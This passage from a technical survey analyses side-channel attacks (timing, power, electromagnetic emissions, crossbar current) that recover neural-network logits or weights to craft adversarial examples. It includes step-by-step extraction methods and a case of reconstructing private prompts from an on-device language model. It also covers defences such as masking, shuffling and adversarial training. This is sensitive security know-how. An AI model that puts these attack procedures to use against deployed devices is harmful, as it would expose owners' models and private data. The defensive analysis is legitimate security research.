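Coqueret and Sentieys argue that profiling has a different advantage over training a substitute, because an attacker can reuse one profile against many networks but may have to train a new substitute for each. At 6,000 requests per substitute, the two methods need equal preparation after 317 target networks. The traces needed for the attack itself remove most of this advantage. Even with GenAttack, altering two images on each network would take 9,960 traces, more than the 6,000 requests needed to train a substitute for it.

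Recovering logits is therefore most justified when the device reveals no usable output and the attacker lacks the data to train a good substitute model. The extra effort matters less then, because easier methods may not work.

### What one wrong logit can do

All these costs are for an attacker who recovers the logits correctly. Coqueret and Sentieys did not test what happens when the recovered logits are wrong, but a small calculation shows that such errors are a risk to the attack.

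Suppose the attacker measures the slope for one pixel with h = 0.05. The table shows the 8-bit logits of the correct class and its nearest rival.

| Image | Correct class | Rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel raised by h | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Pixel lowered by h | 42 | 29 | 13 |
| Pixel lowered by h, one logit misread | 38 | 29 | 9 |

The true slope is (10 − 13) / 0.1 = −30, so the attacker should raise the pixel value to reduce the margin. If the attacker reads 42 as 38, the estimate becomes (10 − 9) / 0.1 = +10. The attacker then lowers the pixel value, and the margin grows. This mistake is plausible because 42 and 38 both have three bits equal to 1 and can produce similar emissions.

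An error of e in one of these logits changes the estimated slope by e/2h. The error reverses the slope's sign if it opposes the true change in the margin and is larger than that change. The 8-bit logits of two nearly identical images often differ by only one or two units, so a small misreading can reverse the sign.

Errors in the other eight logits are usually harmless. But if the attacker misreads a logit of 3 as 96, that class appears to have the highest score, the margin appears to be 42 − 96 = −54, and ZOO records a false success. An attacker who can see the label would notice this at once.

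Each slope depends on at least four logits, two from each query. If the attacker recovers each logit correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right 89% of the time. About 15 of the 128 slopes in each ZOO iteration would then contain an error. With multinomial logistic regression, which recovers logits with an average accuracy of 80%, about 76 would.

ZOO might tolerate the lower error rate, since attacks can succeed even when many signs are wrong. Its update rule, Adam, also limits how far one false slope can move a pixel, because it divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared slopes. But this average changes slowly, so a very large false slope can shrink that pixel's steps for hundreds of updates.

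Errors due to random noise tend to cancel over many iterations. If two logit values produce almost the same emissions, however, the attacker may make the same mistake every time. The attacker could compare the two sets of logits behind each slope and repeat the measurement if any logit has jumped, for example from 3 to 96. This would not catch an error of one or two units, because the real changes are often just as small.

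## Other physical leaks that can replace the scores

Reading logits from a chip's emissions, as Coqueret and Sentieys did, requires long profiling, and a single misread value can reverse an estimated slope. An attacker can instead measure a simpler signal that changes with the scores, or use measurements to copy the model and then attack the copy. The table lists the signals researchers have tried and whether anyone has used them to make adversarial examples.

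| Signal | What it reveals | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running time of a microcontroller | Roughly how many neurons are active | Yes, on two boards |
| Current through a memory crossbar | How strongly each pixel affects the outputs | In simulation only |
| Power consumption of a microcontroller | The predicted class and a rough idea of the confidence | None |
| Emissions of a small computer running a language model | An estimate of the final hidden state, and so of the logits | None |
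| Emissions of a microcontroller during each activation | Whether a neuron is active, and from that the weights | Yes, built on a copy |
| Emissions of a graphics processor (GPU) | The weights of a small network | None |

### Running time

Most networks pass each neuron's value through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active if its value is positive. Programmers often write the ReLU as an if-statement, and a processor may take longer over one branch than the other. Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino (2021), in *Timing Black-Box Attacks*, turned this difference into the first adversarial attack guided by a side channel. On their ARM Cortex-M4 processor, an active neuron took two clock cycles longer than an inactive one. If everything else takes a constant time T₀, the running time in cycles is

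T = T₀ + 2 × (number of active neurons)

The running time contains no information about any particular class, so it can't replace the margin directly. The attack relies on a looser connection. Nakai and colleagues simulated a digit classifier and forced randomly chosen neurons in its first layer on or off. The probability of the correct class fell whether the number of active neurons rose or fell, but misclassifications were more common when it rose. An attacker can therefore look for changes to the image that make the network run longer:

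1. Add ε to one pixel value of the original image, run the network and record the time.
2. Subtract ε from the same pixel value instead and record the time again.
3. Note which of the two changes took longer.
4. Repeat for every pixel value, starting from the original image each time.
5. Move all the pixel values by ε in the directions noted. If the label stays the same, increase ε by 0.05 and start again.

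A symmetric difference needs the same two queries per pixel value, but here the attacker measures time instead of the margin and keeps only the sign of the result. In networks that use a sigmoid instead of a ReLU, an active neuron takes less time, so the attacker chooses the faster change.

One pass over a 28-by-28-pixel digit takes 1,568 runs. In the paper's example, the attack succeeds at ε = 0.15 after three passes, or 4,704 runs. An attacker could probably avoid most of these runs by keeping the directions from the first pass and only increasing ε, which takes one run per attempt.

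Nakai and colleagues attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran a fully connected network for MNIST on the Cortex-M4 and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 on a Cortex-M7. The mean L∞ change needed to fool the network was 0.16 on MNIST, compared with 0.35 for random noise, and 0.26 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.44 for random noise.

Random noise is a weak baseline because the boards also returned a label, which a label-only attack could have used. The paper states that attacks without probabilities need at least 23,000 queries on MNIST, but HopSkipJump reached a median change of 0.167 on another MNIST network after 5,000. On CIFAR-10 the timing attack looks much worse. The best label-only attack in BlackboxBench needed an average of 203 queries with a budget of 0.03, and the timing attack's mean change is more than eight times that budget.

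The timing attack is more useful against a device that returns nothing. The attacker needs the label only to know when to stop, and almost every attack on MNIST succeeded with an ε of 0.25 or less, so an attacker could just use 0.25. The attack also needs no profiling, training data or knowledge of the weights, but it can't aim for a particular wrong class.

It is surprising that the measurements were precise enough to detect a difference of two cycles, which is 17 nanoseconds at 120 MHz. The paper's figures imply that a whole run took about 0.2 seconds. Nakai and colleagues timed the runs with a Python program on a computer connected to the board by a serial link, whose delays usually vary by many microseconds. Their count of 4,704 queries allows only one measurement per altered image, so they could not have averaged out this variation. They don't explain how such a small difference remained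 visible.

The best evidence that the ReLU was the source comes from their test of a fix. They added two instructions that do nothing to the faster branch, so that both branches took the same time. On ten test digits, one for each class, the average change the attack needed rose from 0.135 to 0.38. Random noise needed only 0.27 on the same digits, so the timing no longer helped the attacker. The fix added 56 bytes of code and about 2 microseconds per run, or 0.001% of the running time.

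The attack also did no better than random noise on two faster devices, a Jetson Nano GPU and a Coral Edge TPU (a chip designed for neural networks). Both process many neurons in parallel, so the running time probably doesn't depend on how many are active. Nakai and colleagues expect the leak to return in accelerators that save time by skipping inactive neurons, but they did not test one.

### The current through a memory crossbar

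Some experimental chips store a network's weights as electrical conductances in a crossbar, a grid of memory cells such as memristors. The chip applies the pixel values as voltages, and the currents through the cells add up to the network's weighted sums. Conductance can't be negative, so each weight uses two cells, one for positive values and one for negative values. The total current the crossbar draws includes the current through both cells.

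Merkel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks*, simulated an attacker who can measure this total. If the attacker sets pixel j to a voltage v and all the others to zero, the current is proportional to

v × Σ_i |w_ij|

where w_ij is the weight that connects pixel j to class i. The attacker therefore learns the combined size of each pixel's weights but not their signs.

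In the two-pixel classifier used earlier, the logits are 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂. The currents for the two pixels are in the ratio 3 to 4, so the attacker can correctly infer that the second pixel has more influence. The true slopes of the margin are 1 and −2, but the attacker can't tell from the currents that they should lower the first pixel and raise the second.

Merkel compared these sums with the true sensitivity of the network's loss to each pixel. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.98 when he averaged the sensitivity over all the test images, but for individual images it averaged only 0.26 to 0.70. The current is therefore a good guide to which pixels matter in general, but a poorer guide to which ones matter in the image under attack.

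In the simulated attack, changing the pixel with the largest sum lowered accuracy more than changing a random pixel. Changing several pixels tended to make the attack less successful, because the attacker has to guess a direction for each, and the chance of guessing all N correctly is (1/2)^N. The sums depend on the network, not the image, so 784 measurements are enough for every MNIST digit the attacker wants to alter.

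The current can also help an attacker who sees the outputs. Merkel trained substitute models to reproduce both the target's outputs and its current. On MNIST, with all the output values visible, this increased the damage done by adversarial examples by up to about 20%. On CIFAR-10 the gain was at most about 6%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The benefit disappears once the attacker has made about as many queries as there are pixels, because the attacker can then work out all the weights of a single linear layer from its outputs. These results are for ideal crossbars and single-layer networks, so they are weak evidence of how the attack would work on a real chip with a deep network.

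An earlier result gives some reason for caution about deeper networks. Li and Merkel (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks using Switching Power Information*, simulated a digital chip running a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. They assumed that the attacker could measure how many of these neurons switched from 0 to 1 between one image and the next. Training a substitute to match these counts reduced the mean squared error between its weights and the target's by about 30%. But its adversarial examples transferred no better than they did without the counts, and sometimes worse. Many different sets of neurons give the same count, which may have made the substitute hard to train.

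### Confidence from power traces

Power traces from a microcontroller can reveal something about a network's output probabilities. Sanjaya and Mishra were trying to identify a network's training images, which often receive unusually confident predictions. To explain why their attack worked, they trained classifiers to predict properties of the output from power traces alone. They used a 72 MHz STM32F3 chip and averaged five traces per image.

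The table shows the best results. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers in each category, so always guessing the most common category does no better than chance.

| Property | Categories | Balanced accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 10 | 0.620 | 0.100 |
| Whether the prediction is correct | 2 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Largest probability | 8 bins | 0.283 | 0.125 |
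| Gap between the two largest probabilities | 9 bins | 0.209 | 0.111 |

Each bin is 0.1 wide. Sanjaya and Mishra call the last property the margin, but it is a difference between probabilities, not logits.

Even if every bin were correct, the attacker would in effect have probabilities rounded to one decimal place, which is too coarse for estimating a gradient. A random search with large patches might work despite the rounding, but it would be difficult with readings that are wrong about three times out of four.

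The predicted class is more promising. The best classifier identified it 62% of the time and had it among its top two guesses 87% of the time. An attacker could try passing these guesses to a label-only attack designed for noisy answers. This would work only if the errors varied between measurements, because repeating a query can't correct a mistake that the image causes.

These figures may understate what power traces can reveal. Sanjaya and Mishra profiled with traces from about 16,000 inputs, compared with 1.9 million traces in the electromagnetic experiment, and recovering the confidence was not their main goal. Their network was also unusual in that it classified 94% of its 2,000 training images correctly but only 19% of new ones. The traces for training images and new images differed most during the final search for the largest score. The same operation also leaks in the softmax that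 Coqueret and Sentieys attacked.

### The hidden state of a language model

Alhalawani and colleagues recovered more detailed information when they estimated the final hidden state of a one-billion-parameter language model on a Raspberry Pi 5. The logits they calculated from it ranked the correct token first in 94.3% of tests on profiled words, but the correct token's median rank on unseen words was 54 out of 128,256.

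Reaching that rank took two changes to the training. In the first version, the median rank for unseen words was 1,327. The hidden states for different words share a large component, and the network had learned mainly that component. When the researchers subtracted the average hidden state and trained the network to predict only what remained, the median rank improved to 443. It improved to 54 when they trained the network to rank the correct token above the rest of the vocabulary, instead of only matching the hidden states of the profiled words.

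The profiling also needed a lot of data. With 250 traces per word, the network never ranked the correct token first, even for profiled words. With 500 traces it succeeded in 64.6% of tests, and with 2,000 in 94.3%.

The researchers wanted to recover private text, not to guide an adversarial attack. A second model used the estimated hidden state to reconstruct the user's prompt in different words, and it included the correct keyword in 88.7% of tests. For example, it reconstructed a request to say "hello pregnancy" as a request to repeat that phrase. This is a serious loss of privacy for someone who runs a model at home to keep medical questions confidential.

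Recovering text requires less information about the logits than an attack such as ZOO does. The version with 94.3% accuracy learned to match the direction of the hidden state but not its length. An error in the length multiplies all the logits by the same unknown factor, as in the defence Random Logit Scaling. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the attacker can't compare the margins of two slightly different prompts.

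An attacker in this experiment would also have no reason to search for adversarial prompts through a side channel. The model's weights are public, so the attacker could run a copy and calculate exact logits and gradients. Estimating logits from emissions would help only if the earlier layers were secret and the attacker somehow knew the last layer.

### Copying the weights

When the weights are secret, an attacker can use a side channel to extract them and then attack the copy with true gradients. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) made two copies this way, with transfer rates of 95.8% and 96.7%. Each measurement gave them only one bit, indicating whether a given neuron was active. The attacker must also know the architecture and be able to submit any input.

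A ReLU neuron becomes active when the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant called the bias, rises above zero. The attacker extracts the weights one layer at a time:

1. Find one input that makes the neuron active and another that doesn't.
2. Bisect the line between them to find the point where the neuron switches, which takes about 40 readings of its state.
3. Collect as many of these points as the neuron has inputs. The sum is zero at each point, which gives one linear equation for the weights and the bias.
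4. Solve the equations, then use the finished layer to calculate the inputs to the next one.

For example, suppose a neuron with two inputs switches at (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.2). Both points lie on the line 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 0, so the weights and bias are in the ratio 2 : 1 : −1. The attacker can't determine the overall scale from these equations, but doesn't need to, because the next layer's weights can compensate for it. The attacker also can't tell from the equations which side of the line is active, and works this out by comparing the states of different neurons and checking which choice fits the next layer.

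The fix for the timing attack would not stop this method, because the networks already used a constant-time ReLU, which has no branches. The processor copies the number's sign bit into all 32 bits of a register, giving 32 ones for a negative number and 32 zeros for a positive one, and uses the result to set negative values to zero. Every neuron takes the same time, but the two cases produce different emissions because they switch different numbers of bits.

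The last layer has no ReLU, so Coqueret and colleagues trained it on the labels that the device returned. The extracted copy agreed with the smaller of the two targets on 88.4% of test images, compared with only 21.1% for a network of the same architecture whose layers were all trained on the same random inputs and labels.

The current version of the paper gives separate transfer rates for three attacks, ranging from 90.3% to 98.6% on the same two networks. The lowest rate is for Carlini and Wagner's attack on the larger network. That attack searches for the smallest change that alters the classification, so its images probably lie just beyond the copy's decision boundary, where a small error in the copy matters most.

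All these rates assume that the attacker reads every neuron's state correctly. One mistake can make a bisection converge on the wrong point, so with the 85.9% accuracy of a single real trace, only 0.2% of the switching points would be correct. A majority vote over 13 traces would raise that to 96.1%. Coqueret and colleagues suggest ways to tolerate the remaining errors but have not tested them, so nobody has yet shown these transfer rates for copies made from real, noisy traces.

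The number of traces grows quickly with the size of the network. The smaller target, a shortened version of the image classifier MobileNet, has 5,234 parameters and took about 397,000 queries. The larger has 1.7 million parameters and took about 67 million queries. At 13 traces per query, this comes to 5.2 million and 872 million traces. Recording ten traces a second would take six days for the first network and almost three years for the second. Qaiss and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the difficulty of weight extraction, using power analysis instead.

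Researchers have also begun to extract weights from GPUs, where the timing attack failed. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) target the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano, the parts of the GPU that multiply matrices. They guess a weight, predict how much energy the resulting calculations would use, and check how well the prediction matches the measured emissions. A GPU runs threads in parallel groups of 32. Earlier work predicted the energy of only one thread and treated the others as noise, but Horvath and colleagues include the whole group. They also combine several calculations that use the same weight, since a convolutional network applies each filter at many positions in the image.

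Their target was a network with two convolutional layers, which is tiny compared with the models that normally run on GPUs. In a separate, exploratory test, they detected emissions from one metre away, through glass, while a desktop GPU ran a language model. They aim to show that attackers could steal models, and they don't use the weights to build adversarial examples. They point out that a thief may not need every weight, because many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and only those are secret.

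### When a copy is worth the effort

A copy needs no further measurements, so the traces it takes can pay off if the attacker alters enough images. Suppose copying takes W traces, profiling for logits takes P, and an attack needs S queries per image with n traces each. Copying takes fewer traces in total after

N = (W − P) / nS

images. The table uses 13 traces per query for copying, 1.9 million traces for profiling and five traces for each set of logits. The query counts are the averages given earlier for ZOO and for PPBA, the random search from BlackboxBench, on other CIFAR-10 networks.

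| Network to copy | Compared with ZOO, untargeted (208,384 queries) | Compared with PPBA, targeted L2 (2,076 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened MobileNet | 4 images | 315 images |
| Network with 1.7 million parameters | 836 images | About 84,000 images |

Copying therefore makes sense for a small network and many images, especially if the attacker would otherwise use ZOO. An attacker with an efficient score-based method would rarely need enough images to justify copying the larger network. The comparison favours logit reading because it assumes that five traces would also be enough on these networks, which store values as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Nobody has recovered exact logits in that format.

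A label-only attack is again a strong alternative, and any attacker who can use the copying method can also run one, because copying the last layer requires the device's labels. The best label-only attack in BlackboxBench averaged 4,268 queries per image for targeted L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. At that rate, copying even the shortened MobileNet would take fewer runs only if the attacker had more than about 1,200 images to attack. For untargeted L∞ attacks, the threshold would be about 25,000 images.

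Access to the device matters as well as the number of traces. An attacker may have a device for a few weeks and want to fool identical devices later, perhaps with images chosen on the spot. A copy of the model makes this possible because it works without the device and gives exact gradients for any target class or perturbation budget. The attacker also doesn't need a second board for profiling.

Reading logits suits an attacker who wants to alter a few images, doesn't know the architecture, or faces a network too large to copy. It also has an advantage when the manufacturer updates the model regularly. Each update makes a copied network out of date, but the softmax profile should still work if the softmax code stays the same.

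## Protecting the output layer from measurement

A device that returns only a label, or nothing at all, still computes its logits, so a designer who wants to keep them secret has to protect the computation. Coqueret and Sentieys tested no countermeasure against their attack but said that finding one is crucial. Most of the available protections come from cryptography, and researchers adapted them to neural networks mainly to prevent the theft of weights. The table shows which step of a logit-reading attack each protection should disrupt, and the closest evidence for it.

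| Protection | Step it disturbs | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Recovering a logit from the traces | Leakage test of a complete output layer |
| Shuffling | Combining several traces | Attempts to steal weights |
| Noise | Reading each trace | Attempts to identify training images |
| Random delays | Aligning the traces | Template attack on activation functions |
| Restricted access | Profiling and recording | Argument only |
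| Robust training | Turning logits into an adversarial example | Attacks with exact gradients |

### Why changing the output is not enough

Defences that distort scores, such as Random Logit Scaling, have to load the true logits before altering them. An attacker with a probe could measure the logits at that point, or earlier, and ignore the distorted output. This is an inference from the order of operations, not a measured result.

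A designer could try to scale the logits earlier. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, plus a bias. Multiplying those values and the biases by the same random factor would scale every logit before its true value appeared in the processor. The logits would then differ each time the attacker repeated an image, making the traces harder to combine. This variant is also untested.

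A designer can also leave out the softmax. The exponential function preserves order, so a device that returns only a label can search for the largest logit directly, which also saves time. But the search must still compare every logit, since any of them could be the largest, and with ten classes this takes at least nine comparisons. Coqueret and Sentieys located the leak in NNOM in this search, so removing the exponentials would not remove the leak.

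In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) built a digit classifier without a softmax. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the designer can configure. As soon as the chip computes the score for a class, it compares that score with the highest so far. Without protection, the power consumption during this stage clearly depended on the image.

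Hiding only the final comparison may not be enough either. Sanjaya and Mishra's attack uses power traces to infer whether an image was in the training data. They deleted the part of each trace that covered the comparison, then retrained and repeated the attack. The table shows the chance that the attack ranks a random training image above a random new one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Network | Full trace | Without the final comparison |
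|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, CINIC-10 | 0.907 | 0.906 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.796 | 0.790 |
| Convolutional, CINIC-10 | 0.742 | 0.688 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.746 | 0.674 |

The attack still worked because earlier operations also leaked information. One of them is the last layer, which produces the logits. An attacker could try to measure the exact logits there, but this experiment doesn't show that this would work, because it needed only a yes-or-no answer.

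### Masking

Masking splits each secret value into random shares and processes them without combining them. To store a logit of 42, the device might draw the random number 200 as the first share and use 98 as the second. The two add up to 298, which is 42 modulo 256. On the next run, the shares might be 17 and 25. Each share is equally likely to take any of the 256 values, whatever the logit is, so even a perfect reading of one share reveals nothing about the logit. The attacker has to measure both shares in the same run and combine the readings, which also combines their noise.

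The masking has to begin before the last layer, or the true logit would appear in the processor before the device could split it. Weighted sums are easy to mask because the device can work on each share separately. For example, multiplying both shares of 42 by 3 gives 88 and 38 modulo 256, which add up to 126, or 3 × 42.

Comparing logits is harder. Suppose a rival class has a logit of 30, split into 220 and 66. Its logit looks larger if we compare the first shares, since 220 is more than 200, but smaller if we compare the second shares. The device has to compute the sign of the difference between the logits without revealing it.

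*MaskedNet* (2019) used additive shares like these and tried to hide the sign bit by balancing the chip's power consumption, but the bit became detectable after about 40,000 traces. *BoMaNet* (2020) instead masked the entire network with shares combined by bitwise exclusive-or. Dubey and colleagues extended this design. Their circuit subtracts each class's score from the running maximum in masked form, then uses the masked sign of the result to decide whether to replace the maximum. It also masks the number of the winning class.

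They tested for leaks by comparing the power consumption for one fixed image with that for random images. At each moment in the trace, they calculated

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f² / N_f + σ_r² / N_r)

where μ is the average reading, σ² its variance and N the number of traces, for the fixed (f) and random (r) images. A value beyond ±4.5 counts as a leak. In the masked output layer, t stayed within these limits throughout. This is the most relevant result for logit extraction, because the test covered the entire output layer, including the search for the largest score. But the researchers wanted to protect the weights and didn't try to recover the scores.

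A leak makes t grow with the square root of the number of traces, so a design that passes with 2 million traces might fail with more. This test also can't detect leaks that an attacker could exploit only by combining two shares. Dubey and colleagues ran a test that can detect them on 32 copies of their basic masked gate, and they found a leak with 500,000 traces. A profiling attacker may need fewer traces. Coqueret and Sentieys note that researchers have already used neural networks to weaken masking in cryptography.

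The table shows the overhead that these three papers and *BlackJack* (2023) report over unprotected versions. Lookup tables are the blocks an FPGA uses to build its logic.

| Masked design | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Partly masked network, 2019 | 2.3 times | 2.7 times the lookup tables |
| Fully masked network, 2020 | 3.5% longer | 5.9 times the area |
| Fully masked network, 2021 | 3% longer | 4.7 times the lookup tables |
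| Modified RISC-V processor running a network | 2 times (added delay) | Not given |
| Masking on a general-purpose processor | 141 times (added delay) | Not given |

Some masked designs also use much more energy. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) lists one with an energy overhead of 5.5 times, which would matter in a battery-powered device.

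Masking only the output layer should take fewer resources than masking the whole network, and storing a second share for ten 8-bit logits takes only 10 bytes. But the output layer also needs circuits that the rest of the network uses. In the final version of the design by Dubey and colleagues, the output circuit uses just 50 of 8,740 lookup tables, while the adder it relies on uses 1,572 and the random number generators use 3,112. *CSI Neural Network* (2018), an early proposal to mask and shuffle neural network computations, warned that generating the random numbers for both takes a lot of resources.

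Masking that uses less hardware can introduce new weaknesses. Jap and colleagues describe a design based on modular arithmetic that needed 42.6% fewer lookup tables than earlier protected networks and passed leakage tests with up to a million traces. However, *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later attack broke the design by exploiting power leakage caused by heat.

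### Shuffling

With shuffling, a device processes the classes in a new random order on every run. The third logit in one trace might belong to "cat" and the third in the next to "fox", so an attacker who added up five traces would mix evidence about different logits.

Dubey and colleagues cite a rule from cryptography that hiding an operation among N equally likely positions multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs by N². For a hidden layer with 1,024 neurons, the factor is about a million. For an output layer with ten classes, it is only 100, so an attacker would need 500 traces instead of five to recover one set of logits. At ten traces a second, an untargeted ZOO attack of average length on MNIST would then take 62 days per image instead of 15 hours, but the more efficient NP-Attack would take only 17 hours. These estimates are rough because the rule wasn't designed for profiled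 attacks on logits.

Shuffling has a further weakness against untargeted attacks. Until the attack succeeds, the correct class has the largest logit, so the margin is the gap between the two largest logits. Shuffling doesn't change that gap, and an attacker could try to profile it directly. The search for the largest logit also ends with the same value in any order. Narkthong and Xu (2025) saw a similar effect in *PermuteV* when they shuffled the steps of a sum, because the final total doesn't depend on the order.

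PermuteV is a processor core that shuffles the steps of a loop in hardware. It needs 4% to 6% more lookup tables than the standard core and almost no extra time. On the standard core, Narkthong and Xu needed between 22 and about 1,100 traces to recover each of 16 weights. With the stronger shuffling setting, an attacker without inside knowledge could recover only the first weight, even with a million traces. But the protection weakened as loops became shorter. The shortest loop they tested had 16 steps, and a search through ten classes has fewer.

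Other hardware designs differ widely in overhead. Narkthong and Xu report that their earlier core, ShuffleV, which reorders instructions and inserts dummy ones, runs 13.7% to 41.8% slower than an unprotected core. *BlackJack* reports that its hardware shuffling increases running time by only 0.56% and chip area by 2.46%.

Designers who use an ordinary microcontroller have to shuffle operations in software, and the shuffling can leak their order. The usual Fisher-Yates algorithm divides a random number to choose which items to swap. Earlier researchers read the results of these divisions from power traces and put the shuffled operations back in order. Puškáč and colleagues prevent this by multiplying the random number by a secret value before the division, then removing that value without dividing.

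On a Cortex-M4, the protected network ran 4% to 10% slower than an unprotected one. It also stored two secret arrays, each almost as long as the network's largest layer. An attack that recovered an unprotected weight with a few hundred traces failed against the protected version with 50,000, although the sign of the weight still leaked.

A small output layer has far fewer possible secrets than a large one. Puškáč and colleagues calculate about 2⁴⁵ possible sets of secret values for a layer with 20 inputs. Their formula gives only 18,432 for ten items, few enough for an attacker to try them all. A designer who used this method to shuffle ten classes would therefore have to replace the secrets regularly.

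Developers can't add either kind of shuffling to Google's Edge TPU, because its functions are fixed. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) instead train several versions of each layer and choose among them at random on every run. Accuracy changes by less than 1%, but model size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions. The method protects weights, and it might also hinder logit extraction, because different versions would probably give slightly different logits for the same image.

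### Noise and random delays

A device can add noise by running unrelated operations while it handles the logits. Doubling the noise's standard deviation forces the attacker to average about four times as many traces, so the attacker would need 20 traces per set of logits instead of the five. Masking or shuffling might cause a much larger increase. The extra operations use energy, and take time unless separate circuits perform them.

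Sanjaya and Mishra added artificial noise to their recorded traces. When the noise was as strong as the variation in the trace, their success measure fell only from about 0.91 to between 0.85 and 0.86. Recovering exact logits should be more sensitive to noise than identifying training images, but their experiment doesn't show how much more.

Random delays move each operation to a different point in the trace. A single delay before the softmax would achieve little, because an attacker can recognise the softmax by its pattern and realign the traces. The device would have to insert delays between individual logits, and each delay would add to the running time.

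*A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) tested random delays against a template attack, the same kind of profiled attack that Coqueret and Sentieys used. The delays alone did not fully stop the attacker from telling activation functions apart. The paper instead makes all five functions take exactly 108 cycles. For logits, equal timing would remove only the timing leak, because the emissions would still depend on the bits of each value.

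*Double Strike* (2026) reports that countermeasures relying on approximate calculation have also failed. Designers should therefore be wary of any protection tested only against the attack it was built to stop.

### Shielding and physical access

A metal shield weakens the emissions outside the device and keeps a probe away from the chip. It adds no running time or memory use, but an attacker who owns the device can open it or measure its power supply. Shielding is more useful when the attacker has only brief access or would have to break a seal that the owner checks.

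Sanjaya and Mishra point out that a designer can also make an attack less practical by preventing the attacker from profiling a similar device. This is difficult if the device uses a microcontroller that anyone can buy. A manufacturer could write its own softmax code instead of using a public library, so that a profile made with the library might not match the product. This would slow an attacker down, but not if the code leaked.

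Limiting the rate of runs is another simple measure. If the device accepted one image per second instead of ten, the average ZOO attack would take about six days instead of 15 hours. The limit would also slow the device for its owner, so it suits a door lock better than a video camera.

Physical barriers don't help if the attacker can measure the chip remotely. Mohammadi and colleagues describe attacks on FPGAs shared by cloud customers, in which one customer observes the power consumption of another's neural network.

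### Models that are harder to fool

Developers can also make the logits less useful to an attacker by training the model to resist small changes to its input. In adversarial training, they repeatedly search for the change within a perturbation budget that most increases the model's error, then adjust the weights so that the model classifies the altered image correctly. This takes more computation during training and often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but it doesn't make the model slower or use more memory on the device.

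The two-pixel classifier shows why better measurements can't overcome this kind of protection. Its margin, x₁ − 2x₂, is 0.2 at (0.6, 0.2). Changing each pixel by at most ε can lower the margin by at most 3ε, so no attack can succeed with ε below 0.067. If training changed the margin to x₁ − x₂, it would start at 0.4 and fall by at most 2ε, so an attack would need an ε of more than 0.2. Even an attacker who used exact logits to find the best direction would fail with a smaller ε.

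Real networks have no such guarantee, but robust training still helps against every type of attacker. The adversarially trained network that Uesato and colleagues tested classified many images correctly even when the attacker used the true gradient, which provides more information than recovered logits do. Another adversarially trained network resisted the label-only DPAttack much better than an ordinary network did.

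Adversarial training may not protect a model against kinds of changes that the developer didn't train it to resist. Andriushchenko and colleagues found on MNIST that a network trained to resist L∞-bounded changes can fail almost completely against L2-bounded ones. The developer therefore has to decide which changes an attacker could realistically make before choosing how to train the model.
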